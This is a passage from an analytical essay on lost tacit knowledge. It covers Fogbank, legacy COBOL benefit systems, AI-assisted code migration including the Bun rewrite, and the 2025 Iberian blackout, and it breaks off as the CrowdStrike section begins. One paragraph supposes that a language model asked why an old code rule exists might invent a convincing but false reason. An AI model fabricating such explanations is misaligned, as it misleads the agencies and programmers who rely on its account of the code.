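Polanyi had also seen a case similar to Fogbank in Hungary. A new imported machine for blowing light bulbs failed for a year to produce one flawless bulb, while an identical machine in Germany worked well.

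The impurity doesn't quite fit his idea, though. The cyclist knows how to balance, even if he can't explain it, whereas nobody at Y-12 knew in any sense that the impurity was necessary. The routine preserved the impurity by accident. Y-12 probably lost some tacit knowledge as well. NNSA learned from work in the pilot plant that certain techniques strongly affected quality, and experienced operators may have had a feel for these. If the operators had stayed, that knowledge would have been available, but the role of the impurity might still have been unknown.

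The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied Polanyi's idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), disputing the usual view that the bomb cannot be uninvented because the knowledge is in print. American designers told them that the work depended on judgement that neither textbooks nor computer programs supplied, and that newcomers acquired it over years of working beside older colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi also compared national programmes. If written information were enough, the Soviet Union and Britain, which had help from spies or veterans of the wartime American project, should have developed the bomb much faster than the Americans did. They did not, though smaller budgets may be part of the reason. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design stopped for long enough, with no new generation to learn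 it, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented. A state could build them again, but it would have to repeat much of the inventing.

Fogbank partly supports their argument. After about eleven years without production, making a once-routine product had become a research problem. But their argument was about design, and the setback was temporary. NNSA solved the problem roughly a year after it made the failed batches a priority.

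Practice at the weapons laboratories did not stop altogether either. *The knowledge issue* (2026), an issue of Los Alamos National Laboratory's magazine, describes work on the first new American warhead in nearly 30 years. One physicist at the laboratory says it takes five to ten years to become fully productive in weapons design. The laboratory runs a three-year internal course, on which 10 to 15 staff at a time spend up to 20 hours a week. Ron Cosimi, a retired director of nuclear tests, recalls that knowledge used to pass "from one brain to another" and says much of it has been lost since testing stopped. The laboratory has made over 100 recordings of its experts, many close to retirement. Such recordings can preserve much of what experts are able to put into words.

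### Can institutions outlive their knowledge?

Samo Burja, who founded the consultancy Bismarck Analysis, has built a wider theory on losses of this kind. He uses the term "intellectual dark matter" for knowledge that we can't examine directly but can infer exists or once existed. Astronomers infer dark matter from its gravitational pull on stars, and similarly, a working institution is evidence of knowledge that may not appear in any of its documents. Some of this knowledge is secret, some is tacit and some has already been lost. Burja argues that the people who build an institution understand why it works, but their successors often inherit its offices and procedures without that understanding. The institution can look much the same for a long time, until circumstances change and nobody knows how to adapt it. He thinks a civilisation can collapse when enough of its important institutions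 are in this state, and that its members may not notice it happening.

Y-12 kept its name, site and mission after it could no longer make Fogbank, one of its own products. The weapons complex had a similar problem with the B61 bomb, which needed a plastic that NNSA had stopped making. NNSA tried to develop a replacement, failed, and finally took the old plastic out of bombs it was dismantling.

Fogbank gives little support to the rest of Burja's theory. NNSA was aware of its own decline, since it realised in 2000 that it had lost the process, although it was too confident about recovering it. It also repaired the loss and came to understand Fogbank better than the people who first made it. A collapse of the kind Burja describes would require many such losses at once, including among the organisations able to repair the others. A single case also can't show how common these losses are. The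 public knows about this one because NNSA wanted the material again, and there are no audits of processes that nobody has tried to restart.

### What made recovery possible, and whether AI would leave it in place

NNSA had several advantages. The W76 warheads still in service contained the original material, so NNSA could, at least in principle, compare new batches with it. It also still had the pilot plant, some records and a few people who had worked on the material. The laboratories could tell when a batch was bad. Congress was willing to pay, and the Navy could wait because its old warheads were still in service.

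An organisation that hands its work to AI would keep some of these. Suppose an insurer lets a model settle its claims and after fifteen years wants people to do it again. It would have plenty of samples in its old claims files, though these tend to record what the examiners decided more fully than why. It might also have the model itself. A developer can keep a copy of a model indefinitely and run it again, which is a real advantage over human staff such as the Y-12 operators. However, the insurer would probably be renting the model, so the developer would decide whether to keep it. Like the old Fogbank process, a stored model might also depend on some feature of its inputs that nobody had noticed, and fail when a new form or a tidier database removed that feature.

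Staffing would be the harder problem. Training at Los Alamos takes five to ten years and depends on having experienced people to learn from and real work to learn on. If a model does the junior work, fewer people become senior, and the shortage becomes clear only when the current experts retire, as governments that rely on old software have already found. There is evidence from medicine that skills can also fade in people who stay in their jobs.

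Few employers could spend $69 million to recover one process, and a hospital or a payments office can't stop work for a year while it investigates. The cautious course is to keep some people doing the work alongside the model, but that loses some of the savings that made the model attractive.

AI could also make recovery easier. Los Alamos has built a search tool, Terrier, that uses language models to index old weapons documents and lets cleared staff search more than two million of them by asking questions. Its managers calculated that cataloguing eight decades of documents by hand would take one person about 2,000 years. Terrier returns passages from the documents, so a researcher can check them. No one had written down that the impurity mattered, so no search could have found that. But a tool like this might have helped the engineers find the old reports of failed batches sooner and learn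 that the problem was older than their new plant. The account of Terrier comes from the laboratory's own magazine and includes no test of how often it finds the right document.

### The five questions

Nobody understood every part of Fogbank production until about 2008, when the new team worked out what the impurity did. This kind of ignorance therefore predates AI, as the extension view would predict, and it can go unnoticed in a process that seems well understood. A large model may have a great many such gaps, whereas Fogbank had one, which experiments could close.

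The United States recovered its lost understanding of Fogbank at a cost that a nuclear-armed state could afford. Engineers had to work it out by experiment because they couldn't get it from the documents or the remaining staff. The same approach would be possible for much of the work people give to AI, provided that somebody can still recognise a good result.

The United States had no manual way of making Fogbank and no other supplier. Its fallback was to keep the old warheads working with replacement parts and, later, to have a substitute material in reserve. As fallbacks often do, these measures gave the country more time to recover the production process.

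Production depended on people and lapsed when they left. AI has an advantage here, because a model doesn't retire. But the departures also forced a new team to investigate a process that the old team had been able to take for granted. If a machine had kept repeating the old routine, the gap in understanding would have stayed hidden until the feedstock changed, and by then there might have been nobody left who was used to investigating such problems.

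The failure was fairly well contained. Over a period of months, it delayed one warhead programme, disrupted the Navy's schedule and left an assembly plant idle, but the people who could solve it worked at laboratories that were otherwise running normally. The bad batches were also discovered during production, before any of the material was in a warhead. A hidden dependence in a widely used AI model could affect thousands of organisations at once, and many would discover it when the model was already doing their work.

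## Government systems in COBOL, and the use of AI to read and replace old code

People discovered what had been forgotten about Fogbank only when an attempt to restart production failed. The people who wrote many of the programs that pay benefits and process taxes are also gone, but these programs never stopped running. Because they produce correct payments on most days, an agency can go for decades without discovering what its staff no longer know, and it tends to find out when it has to make a change.

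Much of this software is written in COBOL (Common Business Oriented Language), which dates from 1959. COBOL can do whatever a modern language can, and its commands look a little like English, but fewer and fewer people know it. Even a fluent reader can tell from the code only what a program does, not why it does it.

### How a program becomes the record of a policy

The software for a benefits program starts as a translation of a law. Programmers read the statute, ask officials about the cases it leaves open, and write code that calculates a payment. Then the legislature raises a limit, a court orders the agency to include a group it had turned away, and a neighbouring state changes the format of its wage records. Each time, somebody adds a few lines, often in a hurry. Nobody removes the old lines, because people with older claims may still depend on them. The programmers retire, the manual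 goes out of date, and clerks come to rely on whatever the software tells them. After thirty years, the statute still gives the general policy, but only the code contains the rules for deciding every case. It has become legacy software, meaning old software that is still essential, though its authors have often left and the reasons for how it was written are often lost.

Suppose an unemployment program delays a first payment by seven days if the claim arrives between November and February and the last employer's registration number begins with 83. The only comment in the code is "per JM, 3/84". A new programmer can see what the rule does and run last year's claims through it to count how many people waited an extra week, but she can't tell from the code why the rule exists, which JM could quickly explain. Perhaps numbers beginning with 83 belonged to canneries that laid off workers every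 winter, and a court settlement required the agency to check their claims. Or perhaps another state used to send its wage records on a tape that arrived a week late. She should delete the rule if the reason was the tape, but deleting it may be illegal if the reason was the settlement. And if the agency later ran out of numbers and gave those numbers to hospitals, the rule has been delaying nurses' payments for no reason ever since.

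### Why documents don't replace programmers

Naur (1985), a computer scientist, argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that knowledge like JM's is the main product of programming, and that code and manuals are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone has a theory of an activity if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a benefits program can say what each part corresponds to in the outside world and why it is written that way. When the law changes, she can see which existing feature the new rule resembles, and so where to make the change.

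His main example is a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can carry out. One team had written a good compiler, and a second team wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different machine. The second team had the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and the first team's agreement to give advice. Yet in several major cases it proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's simplicity. The patches ignored facilities that the compiler already had and that the documents discussed at length. The first team saw the problems instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first team's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

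The second team had the information it needed in writing and was keen to do well, but it failed to recognise its own problem in the description. Naur thought that nobody could write rules for this kind of recognition, any more than one can write rules for seeing that two faces are alike. His view is close to Polanyi's view of tacit knowledge.

On Naur's account, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results. Its death becomes visible when somebody asks for a change and nobody can make it intelligently. Naur called it "strictly impossible" to revive a program from its documentation alone, and he advised new teams to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh.

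Naur's phrase "strictly impossible" is stronger than his evidence, two cases that he had seen himself or heard about from people involved. A new team also has more than documents, because it can run the program and watch what happens. The engineers who revived Fogbank learned by experiment something the original makers had never known. Naur's claim that revival is costly and may produce a theory different from the original programmers' is better supported. His advice to start again suits a compiler better than a benefits office, because a programming language usually has a definition outside the compiler. If a program is the only full record of a policy, an agency that discards it may also lose rules that protect people's legal rights.

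### Unemployment benefits in spring 2020

On 13 March 2020 the American government declared an emergency over COVID-19. In the week ending 21 March, new claims for unemployment insurance passed the previous weekly record of 695,000, and they stayed above it for the rest of the year. *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete, 2026) describes how the states' claims websites crashed and people who couldn't file online overwhelmed the call centres. Congress also changed the rules, adding $600 a week to every benefit until the end of July, extending benefits by 13 weeks, and admitting self-employed and gig workers, whom the old rules had excluded.

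All the states had once used COBOL for these benefits, and 28 still did. Several of them looked for COBOL programmers, and some came out of retirement, but there weren't enough. Wisconsin's system had about 8.6 million lines of code, which programmers had been extending for 50 years. In June the state was still processing claims from March. It rejected over 250,000 claims that year, compared with 50,000 to 100,000 in earlier years, and a person had to look at each one.

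Old software affected the law. An adviser to Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, told Navarrete that policymakers would have liked to replace a larger share of each person's wages. Many state systems would have taken too long to make that change, so everyone got the same $600. As a result, the median recipient got more in benefits than they had earned at their previous job.

Before the pandemic, long delays were slightly less common in the COBOL states than elsewhere. This fits Naur's account of a program that works well until somebody needs to change it, but doesn't prove it, because the surge in claims and the new rules arrived within weeks of each other and either could have caused delays.

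Navarrete, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, tried to measure the damage. He compared card spending in the 28 COBOL states with spending in the other 22, before and after the emergency began. In slightly simplified form, his preferred equation is

Y(i, t) = β × COBOL(i) × Post(t) + γ × Vote(i) × Post(t) + s(i) + d(t) + e(i, t).

Y(i, t) is credit and debit card spending in state i on day t, relative to January 2020 and adjusted for the season. COBOL(i) is 1 for states with COBOL systems and 0 for the others, and Post(t) is 1 from 13 March on. The terms s(i) and d(t) account for lasting differences between states and shocks that hit every state on the same day, and e(i, t) is the remaining variation. Vote(i) is the Republican share of the 2016 presidential vote. Navarrete included it because COBOL states leaned Democratic and their residents were more cautious about the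 virus, so they might have spent less regardless of their benefits.

He estimated β, the extra change in spending in COBOL states, at −2.8 percentage points between March and December 2020. The estimate stayed between −2.6 and −2.8 when he controlled for infection and death rates, and then for several other features of the states. He calculated that the old systems had cost at least $40 billion in lost output from April to July alone.

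The estimate depends on how good a proxy voting is for caution. Without the voting term it is −4.1, so one rough measure of political difference removes almost a third of the effect, and a better measure might remove more. The effect is also surprisingly large. Navarrete cites research finding that the $600 supplement raised total spending by 2.7 per cent, so his estimate implies that old software reduced spending in COBOL states by about as much as the whole supplement raised it. Yet the share of claims that took more than 70 days rose by only 2.1 percentage points more in COBOL states, when the average across all states was about 19 per cent.

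Navarrete offers partial answers. The official figures cover only the time after a claimant manages to file, leave out people who gave up, and don't distinguish a delay of eleven weeks from one of six months. Also, when one household cuts its spending, another loses income. The direction of the effect therefore seems fairly secure, but the $40 billion figure much less so.

The study also treats COBOL as a sign that the whole system is old, with a clumsy website and no mobile version. It therefore can't separate the effects of code that nobody understood from those of the other outdated parts. Even in the modernised states, more than 15 per cent of claims took over 70 days in each of the last six months of 2020.

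Even so, replacing the old systems looks like a bargain. Wisconsin signed a contract in 2021 for up to $16.5 million over four years, and at that price all 28 states could have modernised for less than $500 million. If Navarrete's figure were ten times too high, the states would still have gained much more than they spent, provided the new systems worked.

### Why governments keep old systems

For *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked 24 federal agencies to each name the three old systems most in need of replacement. It scored the 69 systems they named and picked out the 11 with the worst scores. These were about 23 to 60 years old and together cost around $754 million a year to run. They included two Treasury tax systems written in COBOL and in assembly language, a notation close to the machine's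 own instructions. Eight of the 11 used outdated languages, and seven had security weaknesses that the agencies couldn't repair without modernising the systems.

Old government programs often ran on new machines. The Defense Department had managed contracts with the same system for 60 years, but the system's oldest hardware was two years old. An agency with enough money can buy a new computer that will run its old programs, but it can't replace the people who wrote them in the same way.

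GAO checked whether each agency's plan included dates, a description of the work, and a decision about what to do with the old system. Three of the 11 systems had complete plans, six had partial ones and two had none. The Defense Department had made a plan in 2015 but never carried it out, because other projects kept taking priority. Agencies mostly blamed a lack of funding. They also have reason to be nervous about replacing old systems. The Department of Veterans Affairs has been trying to replace its health records system since 2001. It abandoned three attempts and halted the fourth in 2023, after complaints from doctors and patients at the first five hospitals, but later resumed it.

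In 2019 GAO put a 45-year-old system at the Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits, on a list of the ten most critical in the government. In February 2025 the agency was still modernising it and expected to need at least two more years. Agencies had by then finished replacing three of the ten systems. The Social Security Administration told GAO that it would continue its work as its budget allowed.

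The review covers only the systems that agencies chose to report, so it can't show how common such old systems are. GAO also gave points for age and for old languages, so the worst scorers were likely to be old. An agency can have a complete plan without anyone understanding the code. But the reported staff shortages and unfinished projects do explain why a cheaper way of reading old programs would attract interest.

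### Anthropic's offer to read the code

In a blog post of 23 February 2026, *COBOL Modernization with AI*, Anthropic said that its programming tool, Claude Code, can trace how data moves through a COBOL system, find parts that affect each other through shared files, and document processes that nobody remembers building. It said the tool can then translate the program piece by piece while the old and new versions run side by side, and that organisations could finish in "quarters instead of years". Human experts would still set priorities, supply knowledge of the regulations, and judge whether the tests were good enough. The post includes no test results.

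After Anthropic said that Claude Code could help modernize COBOL systems, investors sold shares in IBM, which makes the mainframe computers on which much COBOL runs. The shares closed down nearly 13.2 per cent that day, their worst fall since 2000, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s COBOL Bet Shakes Mainframe Economics* reports. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Code can help streamline 'cost-prohibitive' COBOL modernization* reports IBM's reply that moving the code does not reproduce decades of integration between hardware and software. IBM had an obvious interest in saying so, but mainframe specialists told IT Brew's *Can COBOL’ers collab with Claude Code?* (2026) much the same. They said the code is only the starting point, because an engineer must also know what the application runs on and how it recovers from a failure.

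Matt Brasier, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, made a different objection. He told VentureBeat, for its article *IBM's $40B stock wipeout is built on a misconception*, that translating COBOL had been technically possible for a while, but that it cost a lot for little return. He and Anthropic disagree less than it appears, since Anthropic also says cost was the barrier and claims to have lowered it.

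Accuracy matters more than either of them suggests. Rosenbaum, in *Can Claude Code Really Understand COBOL Applications?*, argues that capturing most of an old system's rules is not enough. He isn't a neutral judge either, since his software company, Swimm, ran its own tests of the tools, but the arithmetic supports his argument. If a program contains 10,000 rules and an AI explains 99 per cent of them correctly, 100 explanations are wrong, and an agency can't tell which without checking.

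Some of what an AI reports about old code is easy to check. If it reports that a rule delays certain payments by seven days, a programmer can enter a test claim and see whether the payment is delayed. The reason for a rule is harder to check. Asked why the code singles out employers whose numbers begin with 83, a language model might find the court settlement responsible in an archive that no human had time to search, which would be a real gain. If the archive contained nothing, the model might still invent a convincing story about a tape that arrived late. That would be worse than the old comment "per JM, 3/84", which at least prompts somebody to look for JM.

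### The Bun port

Bun, a set of tools for building and running software in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, is a large program that AI did translate. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to release memory themselves. Mistakes in doing so had repeatedly caused leaks and crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, catches many such mistakes before the program can run. Sumner thought a small team would need a year to rewrite Bun in Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes doing it with Claude in 11 days. Bun then had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner used a model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic had bought Bun five months earlier, so this is an employee's account of his own company's product.

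Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and had it write up the result as a guide. He tried the guide on three of the program's 1,448 files. Then as many as 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each file, one copy translated it, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. At their fastest the copies wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and none of the code worked at first. In later rounds they fixed the compiler errors and then the failing tests. Sumner supervised for most of the 11 days. When he saw a fault, he changed the instructions that had produced it and left the code to Claude.

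Anthropic (2026), in a guide to such migrations, puts the cost at about $165,000 at its public prices. The new version passed every existing test before Sumner's team adopted it. Nineteen faults appeared afterwards, and the team has fixed them. In one benchmark the program's memory use fell from 6,745 megabytes to 609. About 4 per cent of the new code is in sections marked "unsafe", where programmers take over some of the checks that Rust's compiler normally makes. In July 2026 Willison (2026), a software developer outside the company, found the Rust version in his copy of Claude Code, which meant that many people were already using it.

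At Bun's price per line, translating Wisconsin's 8.6 million lines would cost less than $3 million. This is only a rough guide, because COBOL differs from Zig, but it suggests that writing the new code for a migration may come to cost far less than checking whether it is correct.

Bun had unusual advantages. Gergely says in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that such a project needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, and tests thorough enough that a program which passes them can be relied on. Sumner had written the first version of Bun. Its tests made about a million checks and were written in a third language, so they applied equally to the Zig and Rust versions. He also had Claude keep the structure of the old code so that his team could still maintain the program. In Naur's terms Bun was alive, and the people who had its theory kept it through the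 translation. A state benefits office may have few tests and no engineer like Sumner.

Anthropic replies that a program can be replaced even without a test suite, because the old program can serve as the standard. Mike Krieger, who helps lead one of its teams, moved an internal tool from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. He ran seven realistic tasks through both versions and treated any difference as a fault. A benefits agency could run a much larger test, using decades of real claims. But the test would not catch the delay for employers with numbers beginning with 83, since both programs would delay the same people. It would also show little about how easily staff could change the new program, and difficulty making changes was part of the trouble in 2020.

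### Two readings of the remedy

In the hopeful case, AI makes these systems understandable again. An official could ask why a payment was late and get back the lines of code responsible and the law they implement. Programmers who learned the system this way could gradually build an understanding of how it works and why, which some offices may not have had for decades.

On the sceptical reading, the agency replaces one program that nobody has read with another, and the old one had at least been corrected over fifty years. Comprehension debt, the gap between the code an organisation runs and the code its people understand, would start out as large as before. Anthropic's migration guide advises developers to "review loop results, not code". This worked for Bun because Sumner could recognise a bad result. If an agency had nobody who could do that, following the advice would mean deliberately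 leaving its code unread.

Naur did not consider that the model itself might have the theory. By Ryle's test, a model that could explain a program, justify its parts and fit changes into it would have the theory, at least for practical purposes. Naur thought only people could have a theory because it can't be stated as rules, but language models don't get their abilities from stated rules either. If the model had the theory, the program would be alive, in Naur's sense, for as long as the agency had access to the model. But the officials would be in the position of Hardwig's layman, with an expert whose reasons they couldn't check and perhaps no other expert to ask.

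Experiments could help decide between the readings. Researchers could choose a program when the people who wrote it are still available. AI would explain the program to one group of programmers who had never seen it, while another group spent the same time with only the code and the manual. Both groups would then predict what the program would pay on some unusual claims. The original programmers could also write down the true reasons for fifty odd-looking rules and keep them from the model. Researchers could then count how often the model gave the right reason, a made-up reason, or an answer that the reason couldn't be determined.

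A change in the law would be the hardest test of whether AI had restored programmers' understanding of the code. Programmers who had learned from the AI would have to say, without consulting it, where the new rule belonged and what else it would affect. Correct payments would not be enough, because programmers who didn't understand the code might also achieve them by asking the AI for the change and running the tests.

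The hopeful reading seems right about what old code does, because people can check an AI's explanation by running the program, but it is much less certain to be right about why the code does it. Bun is good evidence that AI can translate a program while the people who made it are still present, but only weak evidence that it can do so after they have gone. An agency would therefore do well to have AI explain the old code first, and translate it only once some of its own staff can answer questions about it.

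### The five questions

A competent programmer can usually work out what any one part of a COBOL system does, but there may be nobody left who knows why some parts were written that way. Agencies lost this knowledge as staff retired, long before AI could have been the cause, which is what the extension view would predict. If AI recovered it, that would be the clearest support so far for the view that AI can reduce opacity.

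It is easier to work out what a program does than to recover the recipe for Fogbank, because all the code is available and experiments on a copy take little effort. The reasons it was written that way are in statutes, court files, old memos and the memories of retired staff. AI can search the papers far faster than people can, but somebody has to interview the retired staff while they are still alive.

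People took over part of the work in 2020. The Wisconsin unit that handled rejected claims grew from 16 staff to 140, and Kentucky opened temporary offices where claimants could get help in person. This kept some payments going out, though no office could have calculated every payment by hand. During a migration, the old program is a better fallback than manual work, as long as the agency keeps it running and retains people who can operate it.

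The people who wrote these systems were gone, but agencies still needed staff to change the rules and to handle claims that the software rejected. A clerk who sees the same strange rejection forty times in a week may start to question the rule behind it. If AI handled the rejected claims and made the rule changes, an agency would save a great deal of labour but lose the staff most likely to notice a bad rule.

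Each state ran its own benefit system, so a fault in New Jersey's program could not stop payments in Florida. The states' systems struggled in the same weeks because the same emergency hit them all. If many states had one model translate their code, their systems would be less independent, since a mistake the model tended to make could appear in all the new programs. Having more copies of the model review the code helps only partly, because they could miss the same mistakes. In Bun's case, the reviewing copies of Claude caught bugs that the translating copy had missed, but Sumner also had a compiler and a million checks that didn't depend on Claude's judgement.

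## The Iberian blackout of 2025 and the CrowdStrike outage of 2024

The states' benefit systems failed over weeks, which gave officials time to hire staff and open temporary offices. Other systems fail much faster. On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electric power in about 90 seconds. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update to a security program crashed about 8.5 million computers running Microsoft Windows. AI played no important part in either failure, but both are relevant to a well-known theory of why complicated systems fail.

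### Perrow and his critics

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and set it out in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). The accident began when the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed. A relief valve then opened to reduce the pressure and stuck open, while its indicator light showed only that it had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Each fault was fairly small, but Perrow argued that the people in the control room could not have understood the combination in time.

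He used two variables to explain why some systems are prone to such accidents. Interactive complexity is the extent to which parts of a system can affect each other in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators can't easily see. It is low on an assembly line, where a stoppage at one station visibly holds up the next. Tight coupling means there is little slack between one event and the next. A reactor is tightly coupled because a loss of cooling water needs an immediate response, whereas a university can postpone a lecture for a week if the lecturer is ill.

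Perrow claimed that accidents are "normal", though not necessarily frequent, in systems where complexity and tight coupling are both high. He expected small faults to combine sooner or later in a way nobody foresaw, and the damage to spread before anyone worked out what was happening. Extra safety devices may not help, because they can also interact with other parts. He didn't think better management could solve the problem either. Complex systems need people on the spot with the authority to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need drills decided centrally in advance, and he doubted that an organisation could do both.

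Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley replied that some organisations do. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants that had far fewer serious accidents than Perrow's theory seemed to imply, and called them high-reliability organisations. A carrier normally runs by rank, but during flight operations authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, and a junior sailor can stop a landing. The crew trains constantly, and officers reward people for reporting their own mistakes.

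The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He mostly sided with Perrow because of the close calls he found, some of which safety measures had helped cause, even though the absence of an accidental nuclear war seemed to support the Berkeley group. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 2001 that even Three Mile Island wasn't a normal accident, because a similar valve had stuck open at another plant 18 months earlier and the warning hadn't reached Three Mile Island's operators.

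A theory that predicts an accident sooner or later is hard to refute with a good safety record, but easier to test against what investigators find after an accident. If Perrow is right, they should find minor faults that combined in a way careful people could not have foreseen, whereas Hopkins would expect them to find weaknesses that somebody knew about and nobody fixed.

### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

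A grid operator has to keep voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current, within limits. It does this mainly by managing reactive power, which flows back and forth between generators, lines and equipment without doing any work for customers. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A power line can do either. Roughly, the reactive power it supplies is

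Q(line) = B × V² − X × I²,

where V is the voltage, I is the current, and B and X are constants for that line. When the current falls, the last term shrinks and the line supplies more. So a lightly loaded grid tends towards high voltage.

Most of what the public knows about the blackout comes from an expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The panel's slides in the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) give the main sequence of events, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* adds details from the full 472-page report.

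It was an ordinary, sunny spring morning, and Spain was exporting about 5,000 megawatts (MW). Shortly after noon, power on the grid began to swing rhythmically. The first episode lasted from 12:03 to 12:08, and the panel traced it to power converters, the electronics that connect equipment such as solar panels to the grid, in one area of southern Spain. In the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, large regions of the European grid swung against each other, which is a known pattern. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure, switching on more lines and reducing the flow from Spain to France. The swings died down, but the lines now carried less current, and the voltage rose.

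Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the swings. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use. Operators had to decide to reconnect the rest and then do it manually, and there wasn't time.

| Time | Event | MW lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Small wind and solar units reduce output or disconnect, and local grids draw more power | 525 |
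| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects wind and solar plants | 355 |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current line to France, the last link, stops | |

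The losses up to 12:33:18 add up to 2,535 MW in 78 seconds. They fed on each other because of how Spanish wind and solar plants handled reactive power. Under the rules then in force, a plant absorbed reactive power in proportion to the power it generated:

Q(absorbed) = k × P.

A plant that halved its output also halved the reactive power it absorbed, however high the voltage was. From 12:32 large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, which pushed the voltage up. Safety equipment then disconnected plants to protect them from the high voltage. Those plants stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected.

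Spain's voltage rules left little or no margin for error. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt (kV) grid to reach 435 kV, while the harmonised European limit is 420 kV. Spanish generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, and some disconnected at much lower voltages. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the adjacent 400 kV grid was at 417.9 kV, according to the panel's slides in ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). The device that disconnected it was protecting its 220 kV side, according to the trade publication Enlit.

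Spain and Portugal had automatic defences that cut off some customers to keep the power on for the rest. The defences worked as designed but didn't help, because their designers had planned for a shortage of generation. In a shortage, cutting off customers brings demand back in line with supply, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

### Restoring power and finding the cause

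More than 50 million people lost power. According to the trade site Digital Substation, Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity demand, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations* reports that at least seven people died from indirect effects, three of them from carbon monoxide from emergency generators.

Most power stations need electricity to start, but a few can do a "black start" without it. Operators build a small working grid, or island, around each of these stations, keep its supply and demand in balance, and then join the islands together. Portugal began with two such stations. Spain began with power from its links to France and Morocco, and also used black starts. Several black starts failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to bring power in from neighbouring regions. Rooftop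 solar panels that nobody could control made some islands unstable, and phones failed at local distribution companies and power stations. Even so, eight islands were running in Spain by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00.

The explanation took much longer. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the panel first met on 12 May 2025, issued its factual report on 3 October and issued its final report on 20 March 2026, almost eleven months after the blackout. Part of the delay arose because several Spanish distribution and generating companies were slow to provide good data. The factual report gave the order of events but not the causes, and at that point the panel still did not know why the plants near Badajoz had disconnected.

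The panel found no single cause. Its simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. They also showed that more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept the Spanish and Portuguese grids synchronized with the rest of Europe's.

The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) describes how politicians and engineers had been arguing about whether Spain relied too much on renewables and should keep its nuclear plants. The findings partly support both sides. Renewable plants made the voltage swings worse, but they were following Spanish rules, and they can control voltage if the rules require it. Several large conventional generators that were supposed to control voltage met their targets less than 75 per cent of the time and faced no penalty. The inertia result weakens one common argument for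 keeping the spinning machines, but not the argument that they could have absorbed more reactive power.

It is still not settled who was to blame. The panel left legal responsibility to national authorities, and it found fault with the grid operator, the generating companies and the people who wrote the rules. One decision by the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, looks unfortunate in hindsight. A generating unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before, and another unit covered for it overnight. In the morning Red Eléctrica checked the system and concluded that it needed no replacement for the rest of the day. Experts from unaffected operators in Austria and Hungary led the panel, but its members included staff of Red Eléctrica and the Spanish regulator, who gave it knowledge it needed but made it somewhat less independent.

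The blackout fits Perrow's theory. Engineers understood reactors, transformers and solar plants well, and the operators who calmed the swings were following the procedure. The safety measures helped cause the accident because that procedure raised the voltage and the protective devices spread the failure. ENTSO-E calls it the first blackout of its kind. Perrow's chart of industries put power grids among the tightly coupled systems but not the most complex ones, and the millions of small generators added since then have probably made them more complex.

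Hopkins would point out that many plants had protection settings that departed from the requirements, and that some conventional generators apparently used the manufacturer's default settings for voltage support. The panel also thought the causes closely resembled those of a 2024 grid failure in south-east Europe, and the investigation of that failure had already recommended better voltage support. Nobody had foreseen this particular sequence of events, but people could have known about most of its causes, and fixing a few of them might have prevented the blackout. Perrow seems right about why the operators couldn't stop the cascade, and Hopkins about why it was possible that day.

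### Twenty values and a twenty-first

The CrowdStrike failure was simpler. CrowdStrike is an American company whose program, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of an attack. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor nearly everything the computer does. If an error occurs in an ordinary application, the operating system can usually close it and keep running, but an error in the kernel can crash the whole machine.

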